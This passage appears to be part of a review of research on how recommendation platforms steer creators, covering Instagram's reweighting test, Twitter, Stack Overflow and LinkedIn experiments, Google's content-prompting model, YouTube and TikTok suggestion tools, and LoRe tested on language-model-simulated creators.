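Yao and colleagues prove that a small update of this kind raises welfare when there are many creators and the users fall into equal-sized groups whose tastes don't overlap. For real audiences, whose tastes do overlap, the rule is a heuristic. One weakness is that it keeps adding weight to the least satisfied group until the weight reaches its limit, even if those users dislike almost everything and no creator could please them.

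The platform can apply the weights in three ways:

- **Changing rewards.** It multiplies what a creator earns from each user by that user's weight. This suits a platform that pays creators and has money to spare.
- **Changing the softmax temperature.** It raises the temperature for users with high weights, which spreads their attention more evenly over the candidate items.
- **Changing the number of candidates.** It lets more items compete for the attention of users with high weights.

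Yao and colleagues compared these methods in a simulation with 200 creators and 2,000 users, who were divided into groups of 10 to 1,000. All the creators started close to the largest group's taste. Every method raised total welfare. Changing the number of candidates raised it most and benefited groups of all sizes, while changing rewards helped small groups but slightly hurt large ones. Changing the temperature widened the gaps between groups, which is consistent with Hron and colleagues' finding that exploration draws creators towards the average user.

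For the live test, Yao and colleagues chose to change the number of candidates, the method that had done best in the simulations. It was also easy to add to the existing system, because engineers only had to change how many items the ranking model considered for each user, not the model itself.

### The test on Instagram Reels

The test used two small closed markets, each with a random 3 percent of Instagram's creators and 3 percent of its users. For three weeks, the users in each market saw only videos by its creators, and nobody else saw those creators' videos. This separation avoids the problem Hron and colleagues identified in ordinary A/B tests.

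One market kept Instagram's existing system and the other used the weights. Yao and colleagues measured user satisfaction by likes per impression, the share of showings that ended in a like. They sorted users into hundreds of groups by country, gender and level of activity, and updated the groups' weights every day.

The weights affected only new videos, which were at most a few days old and had not yet reached a set number of impressions. Instagram normally considers such a video for a user only if its predicted relevance to that user is in the top 1 percent. In the test market, the cut-off depended on the weight of the user's group:

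| Weight of the user's group | New videos considered, by predicted relevance |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Top 1% |
| 1 to 1.19 | Top 5% |
| 1.19 to 1.79 | Top 10% |
| 1.79 to 2.13 | Top 15% |
| 2.13 to 2.36 | Top 25% |
| 2.36 to 2.68 | Top 30% |
| 2.68 or more | Top 90% |

No group got a narrower selection than before. Yao and colleagues also departed from the theory by basing the update on the change in a group's like rate relative to the previous two days, instead of on the like rate itself. A group whose like rate was low but steady would therefore get no extra weight for being badly served.

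Likes per impression were 1.13 percent higher in the test market than in the control market. New videos got 0.76 percent more impressions, and videos less than two hours old got 3.7 percent more. The average user watched videos on 0.71 percent more topics. Yao and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant. They also say smaller user groups gained more, but the pattern is uneven. The like rate rose by 0.43 percent in the five largest groups, 1.40 percent in the next 15, 0.75 percent in the next 54 and 1.36 percent in the rest.

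The effects on creators were smaller. Among those with more than 1,000 followers, the number active each day averaged 0.17 percent above the control market. It was 0.2 percent lower in the first week, 0.24 percent higher in the second and 0.48 percent higher in the third. For less popular creators, the average difference was 0.06 percent.

### Better matching or new content?

Yao and colleagues conclude that the weights led many creators to make more content for niche groups, but their figures would look much the same if creators had changed nothing. A looser cut-off lets more new videos through, which almost automatically increases impressions for new videos and widens the range of topics.

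The higher like rate is better evidence. Yao and colleagues point out that loosening the cut-off usually increases the volume of new videos at the expense of satisfaction, whereas both improved in the test. But if the original cut-off was too strict for the selected groups, loosening it only for them could improve both even if creators made the same videos. Comparing the topics that creators posted about in the two markets would help settle this, but Yao and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

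The upward trend among popular creators is consistent with creators responding gradually, and Yao and colleagues suggest that three weeks may have been too short to see the full response. However, the changes are below half a percent, and Yao and colleagues give no significance test. The figures also count active creators, so they give little information about what those creators made. Yao and colleagues offer as further evidence of influence a correlation of 0.2 between how much of a topic the platform shows and how much of it creators post. This could equally arise because the platform has more to show on topics that creators already favour.

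### Do creators respond to more attention?

An experiment on Twitter gives more direct evidence on how creators react when a platform shows their work more often. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, studied 4.9 million users who posted during two weeks in September 2021. For a random third of them, the recommendation system multiplied their tweets' relevance scores by 16. These users received 724 likes, retweets and replies on average, compared with 269 in the control group. The median was 8 in both groups, so most of the increase went to a minority of users.

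In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users spent about six more minutes on Twitter, an increase of 1 percent. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimated that each extra reaction led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on the platform, and the most responsive 1 percent to spend over two minutes more each. Extra reactions also led people to post more and to like more of other people's tweets, and the relative increase was larger for posting.

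A platform couldn't get the same result by boosting everyone, because multiplying every score by 16 would leave the order of the tweets unchanged. The experiment boosted only about 0.8 percent of active users, so it provides little evidence about what a platform gains overall when it moves attention from some creators to others.

Other evidence also suggests that attention increases output. Srinivasan (2023) found that people on Reddit and TikTok more than doubled their rate of posting for a month after one of their posts went viral. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, matched Reddit users who had received strong positive feedback with similar users who had not, and found that the first group went on to post about 2 percent more per day. Unlike randomisation, matching can't rule out unmeasured differences between the groups.

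Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* that Instagram creators posted more often when the platform sent them more traffic, although a non-disclosure agreement keeps the details private. They add that sending more traffic to popular creators often reduced engagement among less prominent ones. They also cite an experiment by Hu, Huang and Zhang on another video platform, in which extra exposure led creators to make more videos without lowering quality.

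The same paper models creators who know their niche and choose only how much to post. The more precisely the platform matches users with their favourite creators, the less a creator gains by posting more, because she is unlikely to lose her own audience or win another's. Suppose two creators are each the favourite of one user, and every post takes the same effort to make. If the platform switches from random matching to giving each favourite 95 percent of her user's attention, both creators cut their output by about four fifths. This suggests that the looser cut-offs on Instagram could also have raised activity by increasing competition for some audiences, whether or not creators learned anything about demand.

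### Fewer stars in the feed

Creators are also users, so a platform can influence them through the work it shows them by other people. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran an eight-day experiment in January 2021 on a large video platform, which they call Platform V in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*. The platform's managers picked a random 15 percent of its most popular creators, who made up less than 0.05 percent of all creators. The recommendation system then stopped showing these creators' videos to a random tenth of users, and another tenth served as a control group.

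Zeng and colleagues analysed a sample of 100,000 people, drawn from the two groups, who had watched and posted videos in the previous month. For those who no longer saw the selected stars, the average popularity of recommended creators fell by about a quarter. These people spent 1.34 percent less time watching videos and uploaded 2.71 percent more videos. Each of their new videos got about as many likes, comments and shares as the control group's, and their follower counts didn't change.

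The experiment did not give these users' own videos any more exposure. Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the extra uploads but cannot separate them. People who watch less have more time to make videos. They may also compare themselves with the creators they see, and think their own chances are better when their feed has fewer stars. If the second explanation is right, the feed affected how users saw the competition and may have misled them, because their own prospects had not improved. But a feed full of stars isn't a fair sample of creators either, and it may discourage people who would do reasonably well.

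### Directing feedback to those who respond to it

LinkedIn has built creators' likely reactions into its ranking. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe a feed that ranks each post by

α · (value to the reader) + (1 − α) · (probability that the reader reacts) · C,

where α sets the balance between readers and creators, and C measures how much the post's creator would benefit from a reaction. In an earlier version, C was higher for creators whom LinkedIn expected to receive little feedback. Tu and colleagues replaced this with an estimate of how much one more reaction would raise the creator's chance of posting again within a week. They trained the model on a month of data sampled from 100 million active users. It rated people who visited LinkedIn about once a month as more sensitive to feedback than daily visitors.

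To measure the effect on creators, Tu and colleagues randomly selected members and changed the feeds of their connections, the people who would react to their posts. The earlier version raised the number of creators who came back to post in a later week by 5.26 percent, compared with a feed that ignored creators' interests. The new version added a further 3.5 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). It produced significant gains on several other measures, including a 4.9 percent rise in contributors who received a timely response. Some of these gains could be due to chance, since Tu and colleagues tested many outcomes and several results were only just significant.

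The sensitivity estimates come from ordinary usage data, in which people who get more feedback may differ in other ways from people who get less. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The live test shows that the ranking term changed creators' behaviour, but it cannot confirm that the model correctly identified the creators who respond most.

### An upvote and what follows it

On platforms that rank content by votes, an upvote both encourages the person who receives it and makes her work more visible. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Between June and October 2022, they randomly gave newly posted questions zero, one or two anonymous upvotes. They analysed 22,856 questions, each by a different user.

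Within four weeks, 28.8 percent of users whose questions got an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1 percent of the control group, a relative increase of 6.3 percent. The upvote also raised the share who answered someone else's question from 16.3 to 18.4 percent, a relative increase of 12.9 percent. A second upvote had no detectable extra effect, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. After twelve weeks, the effect on asking had faded, but users who had received an upvote were still 6.4 percent more likely to have answered a question.

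An upvote also raised an unanswered question's chance of getting an answer by about 8 percentage points. Wachs and colleagues estimate that receiving an answer accounts for at most 20 percent of the upvote's effect on asking more questions but up to 65 percent of its effect on answering other people's. The upvote itself seems to encourage people to ask again, while getting help seems to be a large part of why they help others.

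Missing data make these results less certain. About a third of the intended sample dropped out, mainly because of deleted questions, and the control group lost more than the others. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing users, the combined effect of one or two upvotes could be slightly negative for asking or for answering, but it stays positive for posting anything. The effects of a single upvote stay positive for every outcome.

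Most of this field evidence is about how much people post, but steering also requires changing what they post. Wachs and colleagues describe two experiments that come closer to testing this. Burtch and colleagues (2022) found that Reddit's Gold awards led recipients to post more, and to post things similar to their winning posts. Jiang (2025) gave random upvotes to answers on Stack Overflow, and the recipients wrote 15 percent more answers but no more questions. People therefore seem to do more of whatever gets a good response. Neither experiment tested whether extra exposure draws creators towards an audience they weren't already serving, which is what Yao and colleagues hope to achieve.

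### Does reweighted exposure mislead creators?

In the Instagram test, every extra view and like came from a real user, so the platform gave creators no false figures. A creator could still draw the wrong conclusion from accurate ones. Suppose her videos for an under-served group get 2,000 views each while the group's weight is high, but would get 1,000 at a normal weight. If she assumes the 2,000 views will last, she may buy equipment or drop other work. But the update rule lowers a group's weight as its users become more satisfied, so by satisfying them she helps remove the extra exposure that attracted her. She could also underrate her videos because their like rate falls. When the platform shows them to less closely matched users, a smaller share may like them, even if the videos are as good as before.

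However, ordinary view counts are also a biased measure of demand, because they depend on the ranking rule and on what rivals make. In the five-user example, a central creator who moved slightly west would see her earnings fall and conclude that moving west was unprofitable, although going all the way would double her earnings. Halving the central user's weight makes the creator's small experiments a better guide to where she is needed.

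The field experiments differ in how honest their signals were. On Stack Overflow, researchers gave the upvotes at random, so a user who thought one meant that somebody valued her question was mistaken. Mummalaneni and colleagues thought it unacceptable to invent engagement figures, so they used a boost to attract real reactions. But users couldn't see the boost or how often Twitter showed their tweets, so they might have credited their own writing for the extra reactions. They also spent more time on Twitter after the boost ended, when their recent likes were a poor guide to how many they would get next.

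By Sobel's definition, an undisclosed boost can be deceptive even when every figure is accurate, because the platform could have explained the boost and left the creator better informed. Under Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's definition, a platform does not deceive creators who know the weighting rule and allow for it. Yao and colleagues do not mention telling creators about the weights. A platform could disclose a boost by reporting the resulting views separately and warning that they may not last. It would lose the creators who had moved only because they overestimated their audience, but the extra exposure could still attract others as a subsidy.

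A platform might not need the subsidy if it told creators where the unserved users were. In the five-user example, a central creator who learned that the western user had no close match could move there at once and double her earnings, without the platform changing anyone's weight. As in the niche example, though, the platform would have to avoid sending both central creators in the same direction.

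## Google's proposal to suggest content to creators and promise them an audience

A creator who hears that some users are badly served may still not make anything for them, because she may doubt that they will see her work or that she could make something they would like. Working at Google Research, Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier model both doubts in *Content Prompting* (2023) and propose that platforms send creators prompts. A prompt suggests a kind of content and promises a minimum audience for it in the next period. They tested the idea only in simulations.

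Boutilier and colleagues compare finding the ideal arrangement of creators to choosing sites for facilities close to the people who use them. But a platform can't put creators wherever it wants, so each move has to look worthwhile to the creator who makes it.

### Why creators stay with the wrong content

In the model, each creator makes one kind of content per period. Her skill at it is a number from 0 to 1. Her audience is the number of users the platform sends her, weighted by how well that kind of content suits them. In the simplest version, she earns her skill multiplied by her audience, which is also the total value that users get from her work. She has no production costs. She isn't sure of her skill or her audience, so she picks the kind of content she believes will earn her the most in the coming period. She learns what it is really worth by making it, but learns nothing about the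 alternatives.

Suppose a creator believes that option 1 is worth 5 and option 2 is worth 10, when they are worth 8 and 6. She tries option 2 and earns 6. That is still more than the 5 she expects from option 1, so she stays with option 2 and never finds out that option 1 would earn her 8. Creators discover their overestimates by acting on them, but an underestimate can last indefinitely. The loss has no upper limit, since she would ignore option 1 even if it were worth 800.

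Prasad and colleagues note that she would escape this trap if she assumed untried options were good until she had tried them. Real creators have reasons not to, since new content takes resources to make, they can't control who sees it, and they may dislike risk. A promised audience removes part of that risk.

### How large a promise it takes

The effect of a prompt depends on the creator's trust in the platform, λ, which runs from 0 to 1. After a prompt, her estimate of the audience becomes

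(1 − λ) × (her previous estimate) + λ × (the promised audience).

Suppose she puts her skill at option 1 at 0.5 and its audience at 10, which is why she values it at 5. To match the 6 she earns now, she has to expect an audience of 12. If she trusts the platform completely, a promise of 12 is enough. At λ = 0.5 the platform has to promise 14, and at λ = 0.25 it has to promise 18. In general, the smallest promise that works is

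(1/λ) × [v/s − (1 − λ)a],

where v is the most she expects to earn from any alternative, and s and a are her estimates of her skill and audience for the suggested content.

Whether the platform can keep its promise depends on what she is wrong about. If she is right about her skill and option 1 would draw an audience of 16, the platform can deliver 12 or 14 without changing its recommendations, but not 18. If instead the audience is 10 and her skill is 0.8, even a promise of 12 exceeds what option 1 would normally attract, so the platform has to add 2 to her audience for one period. She then learns her skill and stays for the usual audience, which earns her 0.8 × 10 = 8. The extra exposure is temporary, unlike exposure that a creator receives as an ongoing reward.

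Prompts change a creator's beliefs about her audience but not about her skill. If she put her skill at 0.05, she would have to expect an audience of 120 to follow a prompt. A platform with 100 users, each counting for at most 1, could not credibly promise her that.

### Building trust with easy promises

Prasad and colleagues recommend building a creator's trust before suggesting new content, because a creator who trusts the platform can be persuaded with a smaller promise. The platform first suggests that she keep making what she already makes, and promises her the audience she already gets. Once her trust reaches a chosen threshold, the platform suggests the new content and promises the smallest audience that will persuade her to make it.

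Her trust depends on how accurate the last promise was, where

accuracy = 1 − |promised audience − delivered audience| / (number of users on the platform).

If the promise's accuracy is higher than the creator's current trust, her trust rises by η times the accuracy, up to a maximum of 1. If it is lower, her trust falls by η times the accuracy, but never below 0. The learning rate η differs between creators. When a creator's audience is steady, a promise of that same audience is perfectly accurate, so at η = 0.1, ten such promises raise her trust from 0 to 1.

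Theorem 1 applies when each creator has a steady audience and learns what a kind of content is worth by making it once. The platform tries to steer each creator to the content that would be best for users, given what everyone else makes. If some feasible promise can persuade her to make that content, she starts after about 1/η periods and continues without further prompts. The theorem also shows that no policy with the same outcome does better at keeping her trust from falling along the way.

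Theorem 2 allows audiences to vary by chance and creators to need several tries before they can judge new content. Whenever trust drops below the threshold, the platform returns to easy promises before suggesting the target again. The creator still ends up at the target with high probability, but the time limit that the theorem guarantees is very long. It is proportional to

T³Λ² / (η²δ²),

where T is the number of tries she needs, Λ is the trust threshold and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With T = 10, Λ = 0.9 and both η and δ at 0.1, this comes to 8.1 million periods, before multiplying by a constant. Creators may move much sooner in practice. A lower threshold shortens the wait but requires larger promises, which are harder to keep.

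These theorems rely on a very forgiving trust rule, which divides the error by the platform's whole user base. On a platform with 1,000 users, promising an audience of 12 and delivering nobody counts as 98.8 percent accurate, and a creator whose trust was 0.9 would trust the platform more after this broken promise. When trust does fall, it falls less for a larger error, which is presumably unintended. Real creators might react much more strongly to a single broken promise.

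### Reaching distant content in steps

A platform may be able to move a creator in several steps when no single promise would be enough. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a creator whose success with snorkelling videos convinces her she could also make scuba videos. Suppose she trusts the platform fully and earns 6 now, and the platform can promise at most 30. She puts her scuba skill at 0.1, so she would need a promise of 60 to try scuba. But she puts her snorkelling skill at 0.5, so a promise of 12 is enough for her to try snorkelling. If the snorkelling videos earn her the expected 6 and raise her estimate of her scuba skill to 0.3, a promise of 20 will persuade her to try scuba.

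Finding the shortest path of this kind is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Theorem 3 concerns a simpler procedure, in which the platform suggests the target as soon as a promise could persuade the creator to try it. Until then, it suggests whichever available content would most raise her estimate of what the target is worth. The resulting path is at most r/w times as long as the shortest one, where r is how much she must believe the target is worth before a promise can persuade her, and w is the smallest amount that any step on the shortest path adds to her estimate.

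The theorem assumes that making one kind of content never makes a creator's beliefs about another kind less accurate. But a creator whose snorkelling videos flopped might wrongly conclude that her scuba videos would fail too.

### Moving several creators together

The three theorems assume that all other creators keep making the same content. When several creators could change what they make, planning for one at a time can fail, as Prasad and colleagues show with an example of two creators who should swap topics.

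Suppose 10 users want only cookery videos and another 10 want only gardening videos. Ana makes cookery videos and Ben makes gardening videos, each with a skill of 0.5, but each has a skill of 0.9 at the other's topic. Users get a total value of 10 now and would get 18 if the two creators swapped topics. If only Ana moves, the gardening users get 9 from her and the cookery users get nothing, so the total falls to 9. A platform that looked for the best move for one creator at a time would therefore leave both where they are. To get them to swap, it has to prompt both in the same period and promise each the users that the other is leaving.

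Prasad and colleagues plan such moves with a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solution specifies what every creator makes in each period, who sees it, which prompts the platform sends and what audiences it promises. The program looks for the plan with the highest average user welfare. One of its constraints is

Aud(k, t) ≥ C(k, j, t − 1) × Act(k, j, t),

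where C is the audience that the platform promised creator k in the previous period for making content j. Act is 1 if she makes that content and 0 if she doesn't, and Aud is the audience she gets. Any creator who accepts a prompt must therefore receive at least the promised audience. The program assumes in turn that creators believe every promise completely.

### What the simulations found

Prasad and colleagues compared the best plan with prompts to the best plan without them. Under both plans, the platform adapted its recommendations as creators changed their content. Some simulated markets were wholly artificial, with 5 creators, 50 users and 10 periods. Others took users' tastes from MovieLens film ratings and had 10 creators, 100 users and 5 periods. The table gives average gains in user welfare. Its last column compares adaptive recommendations with fixed ones, both without prompts.

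| Data | Kinds of content | Gain from prompts, final period | Gain from prompts, all periods | Gain from adapting recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10 | 3.4% | 5.8% | 24.5% |
| Artificial | 20 | 9.3% | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| MovieLens | 10 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 25.2% |
| MovieLens | 20 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 61.8% |

Prompts helped more in the artificial markets when there were more kinds of content, because creators then had more to overlook. The gains averaged 9.3 percent but varied widely between markets, with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points. In the larger MovieLens markets, prompts also reduced the number of poorly served users. But in every row of the table, adapting recommendations to what creators made helped far more than prompting did.

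These gains are close to a best case, because the simulated platform has complete information about users' tastes and creators' skills and beliefs. The gains also depend on how wrong creators' beliefs are to begin with. Prasad and colleagues had no data on that, so they invented the mistaken beliefs for both the MovieLens markets and the artificial ones.

The method does not yet scale to real platforms. With 50 kinds of content, 10 creators, 100 users and 5 periods, the software had not found a workable plan after 12 hours. Prasad and colleagues suggest breaking the problem into separate plans for each creator, or learning a prompting policy by reinforcement learning.

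### Are the promises honest?

The constraint on delivered audiences rules out any joint plan that would break a promise. The method Prasad and colleagues sketch for larger markets likewise considers only "honest" combinations of promises and audiences, in which the creator always gets at least the audience the platform promised.

The policy for a single creator has no such safeguard. The platform promises the smallest audience that will persuade her, whether or not its recommendations will deliver it. Prasad and colleagues say that her trust may suffer if the audience falls short, but that the platform can rebuild it. Some shortfalls would be bad luck, since audiences vary, but others would be misreporting, because the platform would know in advance that it was promising too much.

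A creator can gain from such a promise. If she underestimates her skill, as in the earlier example, the platform could promise an audience of 12 and deliver the usual 10, and she would earn 8 instead of 6. By Sobel's definitions, this promise is a lie and is deceptive, but it is not damaging, because it leads her to the better decision. However, the platform could get the same result honestly by giving her the extra audience for one period. Lying only spares it from providing that extra audience, and reduces trust that it may need for its next suggestion.

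A platform can also keep its promise and leave the creator worse off, because the promise covers her audience, not her earnings. Suppose she believes her skill is 0.5 when it is 0.3. A promised audience of 12 persuades her to give up an income of 6, because she expects to earn 12 × 0.5 = 6, but she then earns 12 × 0.3 = 3.6. The platform knows her true skill in this model, so it has withheld a fact that would have changed her mind. This could happen when the platform moves her in several steps, since the procedure in Theorem 3 selects steps by what she will learn from them, without considering the income she may lose. Guaranteeing her earnings instead of her audience would protect her better.

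Creators in the model also think only about the next period and don't ask why the platform is making a promise. A creator who foresaw the policy would have little reason to trust the platform for keeping its easy promises, since it loses nothing by keeping them and would do so even if it meant to break the later one. Better grounds for trust would be a contract, compensation for missing viewers, or evidence that the platform had kept promises when it stood to lose by doing so.

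The creator might also hold out for a larger promise. In the example where she underestimates her skill, the platform has to promise 12 if she trusts it fully and 14 if her trust is 0.5. If the platform keeps its promises, she gains by seeming to trust it less than she does.

The creator may still switch even if she foresees that the extra exposure will end, as long as she believes the promise and can switch freely. She expects to earn 0.5 × 12 = 6, the same as before, and can return to her old content if the new content disappoints. But if she has to buy equipment or risks losing followers, a guarantee for one period may not be enough. Prasad and colleagues assume that creators are short-sighted and say that future work should relax this assumption. Boutilier and colleagues treat strategic behaviour by creators as an open research problem.

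### Suggestion tools at YouTube and TikTok in 2026

YouTube and TikTok both suggest topics to creators, but neither company's descriptions of its tools mention promising them an audience. YouTube's help page describes Ask Studio as an AI assistant that can suggest video ideas, titles and thumbnails. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube expands AI-powered creative chatbot to all mobile users* that it became available to all mobile users in November 2026. The only channel and audience data it uses are the creator's own, which limits what it can tell her about users she has never reached. YouTube warns that the answers may vary in quality and accuracy and do not reflect its views.

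Another YouTube tool, the Trends tab, comes closer to reporting unmet demand. It shows creators "content gaps", searches for which viewers can't find enough good results, and rates the audience's interest in a topic from very low to very high. Net Influencer's *YouTube Tests Redesigned Studio Analytics With AI Insight Cards* reports that in July 2026 YouTube began testing a replacement called Research. Research lists other channels' videos with a score that appears to measure how far each video outperformed its channel's usual results. Creators can limit the list to videos that their own viewers watch.

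OutlierKit's *YouTube Built Its Own Outlier Finder Into Studio* (2026) argues that this filter hides formats that a channel's viewers haven't discovered yet, and that channels with similar audiences will get nearly identical lists. OutlierKit sells a competing product, but both objections match problems in the prompting model. A creator who underestimates an untried topic won't learn much about it from what her current viewers watch. If many creators follow the same list, they may compete for the same users because nobody has coordinated their choices.

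YouTube also offered creators ideas through its Inspiration tab, which launched worldwide in July 2025, according to YouTube's *Creator updates*. OutlierKit reports that YouTube began phasing it out in August 2026 and now directs creators to Ask Studio. The tab showed nine ideas based on the creator's channel, with "prediction signals" about how each might perform. YouTube's instructions encouraged creators even when those signals were poor: "Low audience interest is a chance to introduce a new topic". YouTube thus encouraged creators whatever the demand, like the platform that always wants the documentary made. The interest rating could still be informative because it showed creators when demand was low.

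TikTok's *Get inspired with Creator Search Insights* (2024) introduced a tool that shows creators what people often search for. Creators can filter for topics that few videos cover, and a "Recommended Topic" label marks those with high potential for engagement. The tool also shows how a creator's posts perform in search, according to TikTok's Help Center, as cited in Kim's marketing guide for 2026. Adobe Express' *The truth about TikTok's suggested searches* (2026) draws on a survey of 554 American creators about the search suggestions they see in the app.

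TikTok goes further than YouTube by linking its suggestions to pay. It said in 2024 that search value would count in its Creator Rewards Program, and that covering in-demand topics would raise a video's search value. A creator who follows a suggestion may earn more if people watch the video, but she still bears the risk that they won't.

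## Learned suggestions tested on simulated creators

A list of trending topics gives every creator the same advice, although the best topic for each creator depends on what the others make. In *Towards Long-Term User Welfare in Recommender Systems via Creator-Oriented Information Revelation*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose LoRe, a system that learns which genre to suggest to each creator. They tested it on simulated creators and users. Unlike Google's prompts, LoRe's suggestions come with no promise of an audience, and the system does not change the platform's ranking algorithm.

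### How LoRe learns what to suggest

In each round of the simulation, the platform sends its suggestions, creators make new items, and users click on or skip what the platform recommends. LoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. The information it receives each round, called the state, is the genre each creator made in the previous round. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the state also includes an estimate of how likely each creator is to follow a suggestion. LoRe's action is to suggest one genre or none to each creator, and its reward is the total number of clicks in the round.

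With 50 creators and 14 genres, there are 15⁵⁰ possible sets of suggestions, far too many to compare. LoRe therefore uses a neural network, the actor, to produce 15 probabilities for each creator, one for each genre and one for no suggestion. It then draws her suggestion at random using those probabilities. A second network, the critic, estimates how many clicks will follow from a given state, counting later clicks for less. After each round, LoRe compares the result with the critic's estimate:

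δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s),

where R is the number of clicks in the round, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after it, and γ is the discount on later clicks. Suppose the critic expected 1,000 clicks in total, the round brought 120, and the critic now expects 1,010 more. If γ is 0.9, δ is 120 + 909 − 1,000 = 29, so the round went better than expected. LoRe combines these differences over several rounds, then makes suggestions that did well more likely and those that did badly less likely. It limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. It also adjusts the critic to make its estimates more accurate.

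Because the reward is the total for the whole market, LoRe can learn to coordinate creators. In the earlier example of two creators and a niche, total views are highest when exactly one creator moves, so LoRe could learn to always send the suggestion to the same one. It could not pick one of the two at random each time, because it draws each creator's suggestion separately. If each had a 50 percent chance of getting the suggestion, half the time it would go to both or to neither.

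Boutilier and colleagues point out that a platform that finds unmet demand still has to describe it in a way creators can act on. LoRe makes this easier by suggesting only broad genres, but creators then have to work out what people want within a genre.

### More clicks and more active creators

The main test had 50 creators and 100 users, all played by LLaMA3-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. Zhao and colleagues based the simulated markets on YouTube data and Amazon reviews of video games. Each creator had a trust level between 0 and 1, the probability of following a suggestion. When a creator didn't follow one, the language model chose the creator's genre. Creators left the platform after ten rounds in a row without a click.

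The table compares LoRe with three alternatives. One is Yao and colleagues' reweighting method, which rewards creators more for serving users who are badly served. Another suggests the genre with the most clicks to every creator.

| Method | Clicks per round, YouTube | Clicks per round, Amazon | Active creators, YouTube | Active creators, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 127.1 | 81.4 | 16.3 | 14.7 |
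| Reweighted rewards | 110.9 | 47.4 | 15.6 | 10.5 |
| Most-clicked genre for everyone | 104.9 | 60.1 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| No suggestions | 101.2 | 29.6 | 11.8 | 9.7 |

LoRe raised clicks by 26 percent on the YouTube data and by 175 percent on the Amazon data, compared with no suggestions. Most Amazon users in the data favour a single genre, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is why methods based on exposure or rewards did worse there.

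Suggesting the most-clicked genre works less well because total clicks are a poor guide to where another item would help. Suppose 20 comedy videos get 60 clicks in total and two gardening videos get 20. The rule recommends comedy, although gardening videos average 10 clicks each and comedy videos only 3. A new comedy video may mostly take clicks from the others, but if it adds any, comedy's total rises and the rule keeps recommending comedy. The rule still doubled clicks on the Amazon data, perhaps because so many of those users wanted the same thing.

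LoRe also produced the most varied content. Zhao and colleagues measure diversity by entropy, which is highest when all genres are equally common. On the Amazon data, entropy rose from 2.55 without suggestions to 3.46 with LoRe. If they used base-2 logarithms, this is like going from about six equally common genres to eleven. On the YouTube data, it rose only from 3.18 to 3.26, or from about 9.0 genres to 9.6.

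Such a small change in variety is unlikely to explain all of the extra clicks on the YouTube data. The number of active creators rose much more, by 38 percent, and clicks per active creator fell from about 8.6 to 7.8. On the Amazon data, clicks per active creator rose from about 3.1 to 5.5. Individual creators also worked in more genres under LoRe than without suggestions, but simulated creators lose nothing by switching genre, unlike real ones.

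### Other simulated creators and levels of trust

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with four other kinds of simulated creator. Two used different small language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The other two followed simple rules. One adjusted its content gradually in response to user feedback, and the other chose its next content at random, with probabilities that depended on past clicks. LoRe got more clicks than the alternatives with all four. With two other recommendation algorithms, it raised clicks in the final round by 18 and 26 percent compared with no suggestions.

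These results show that LoRe can adapt to several sets of rules for how creators behave. However, LoRe learns by trial and error in the simulated market, while simple rules such as recommending the most-clicked genre involve no such training. Part of LoRe's advantage could therefore come from learning the habits of these particular simulated creators. The table also includes no method that sends random suggestions, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes simply from getting creators to try different genres.

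Zhao and colleagues drew creators' starting trust from bell curves centred on 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and found that lower trust reduced clicks only slightly. But the curves had a standard deviation of 1 and were cut off at 0 and 1, which made them almost flat. Average starting trust was therefore about 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, so the test compared nearly identical average levels of trust and barely covers a platform that most creators distrust.

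A creator's trust could also change during this test. When she followed a suggestion, her trust rose or fell by the proportional change in her clicks, so a drop from 10 clicks to 6 reduced it by 0.4. In Google's model, trust instead changes when promises are kept or broken.

Zhao and colleagues also combined LoRe with two methods that share exposure more fairly among creators. Compared with LoRe alone, the better combination raised clicks from 137.5 to 146.0 on the YouTube data and from 95.1 to 102.0 on the Amazon data. But LoRe alone had scored only 127.1 and 81.4 in the main test. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is larger than the gain from combining the methods.

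### Language models as stand-ins for creators

Researchers used language models to simulate users before they used them to simulate creators. The survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes newer simulators that include both, so that researchers can study how the supply of content changes over time. One of these is CreAgent, which Zhao and colleagues used. Given a description of a creator's past work and results, a language model can choose what content she makes without a formula for what she is trying to maximise.

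Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on whether such simulated creators respond to platform suggestions as people do. Their main test doesn't address this question, because each creator's trust level determines whether she follows a suggestion, and the language model determines only what she does when she doesn't follow it.

Simulated users raise a similar problem. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) reports that language-model users match human preferences more closely when they have a realistic daily life, but its tests cover fairly short periods. It warns that further work is especially important if a platform uses simulated users to train a system that influences people over time. LoRe is such a system, since it uses simulated clicks to learn which suggestions work.

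In another simulated market, advice to creators had much smaller effects. In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write three-day plans for creators, with themes, captions and hashtags based on current trends and each creator's recent results. They compared these plans with a fixed template. Average watch time was 9.67 seconds with GPT-4 and 9.68 with the template. Income from viewers' gifts was 3.6 percent higher with GPT-4, but the difference was smaller than the typical variation between runs.

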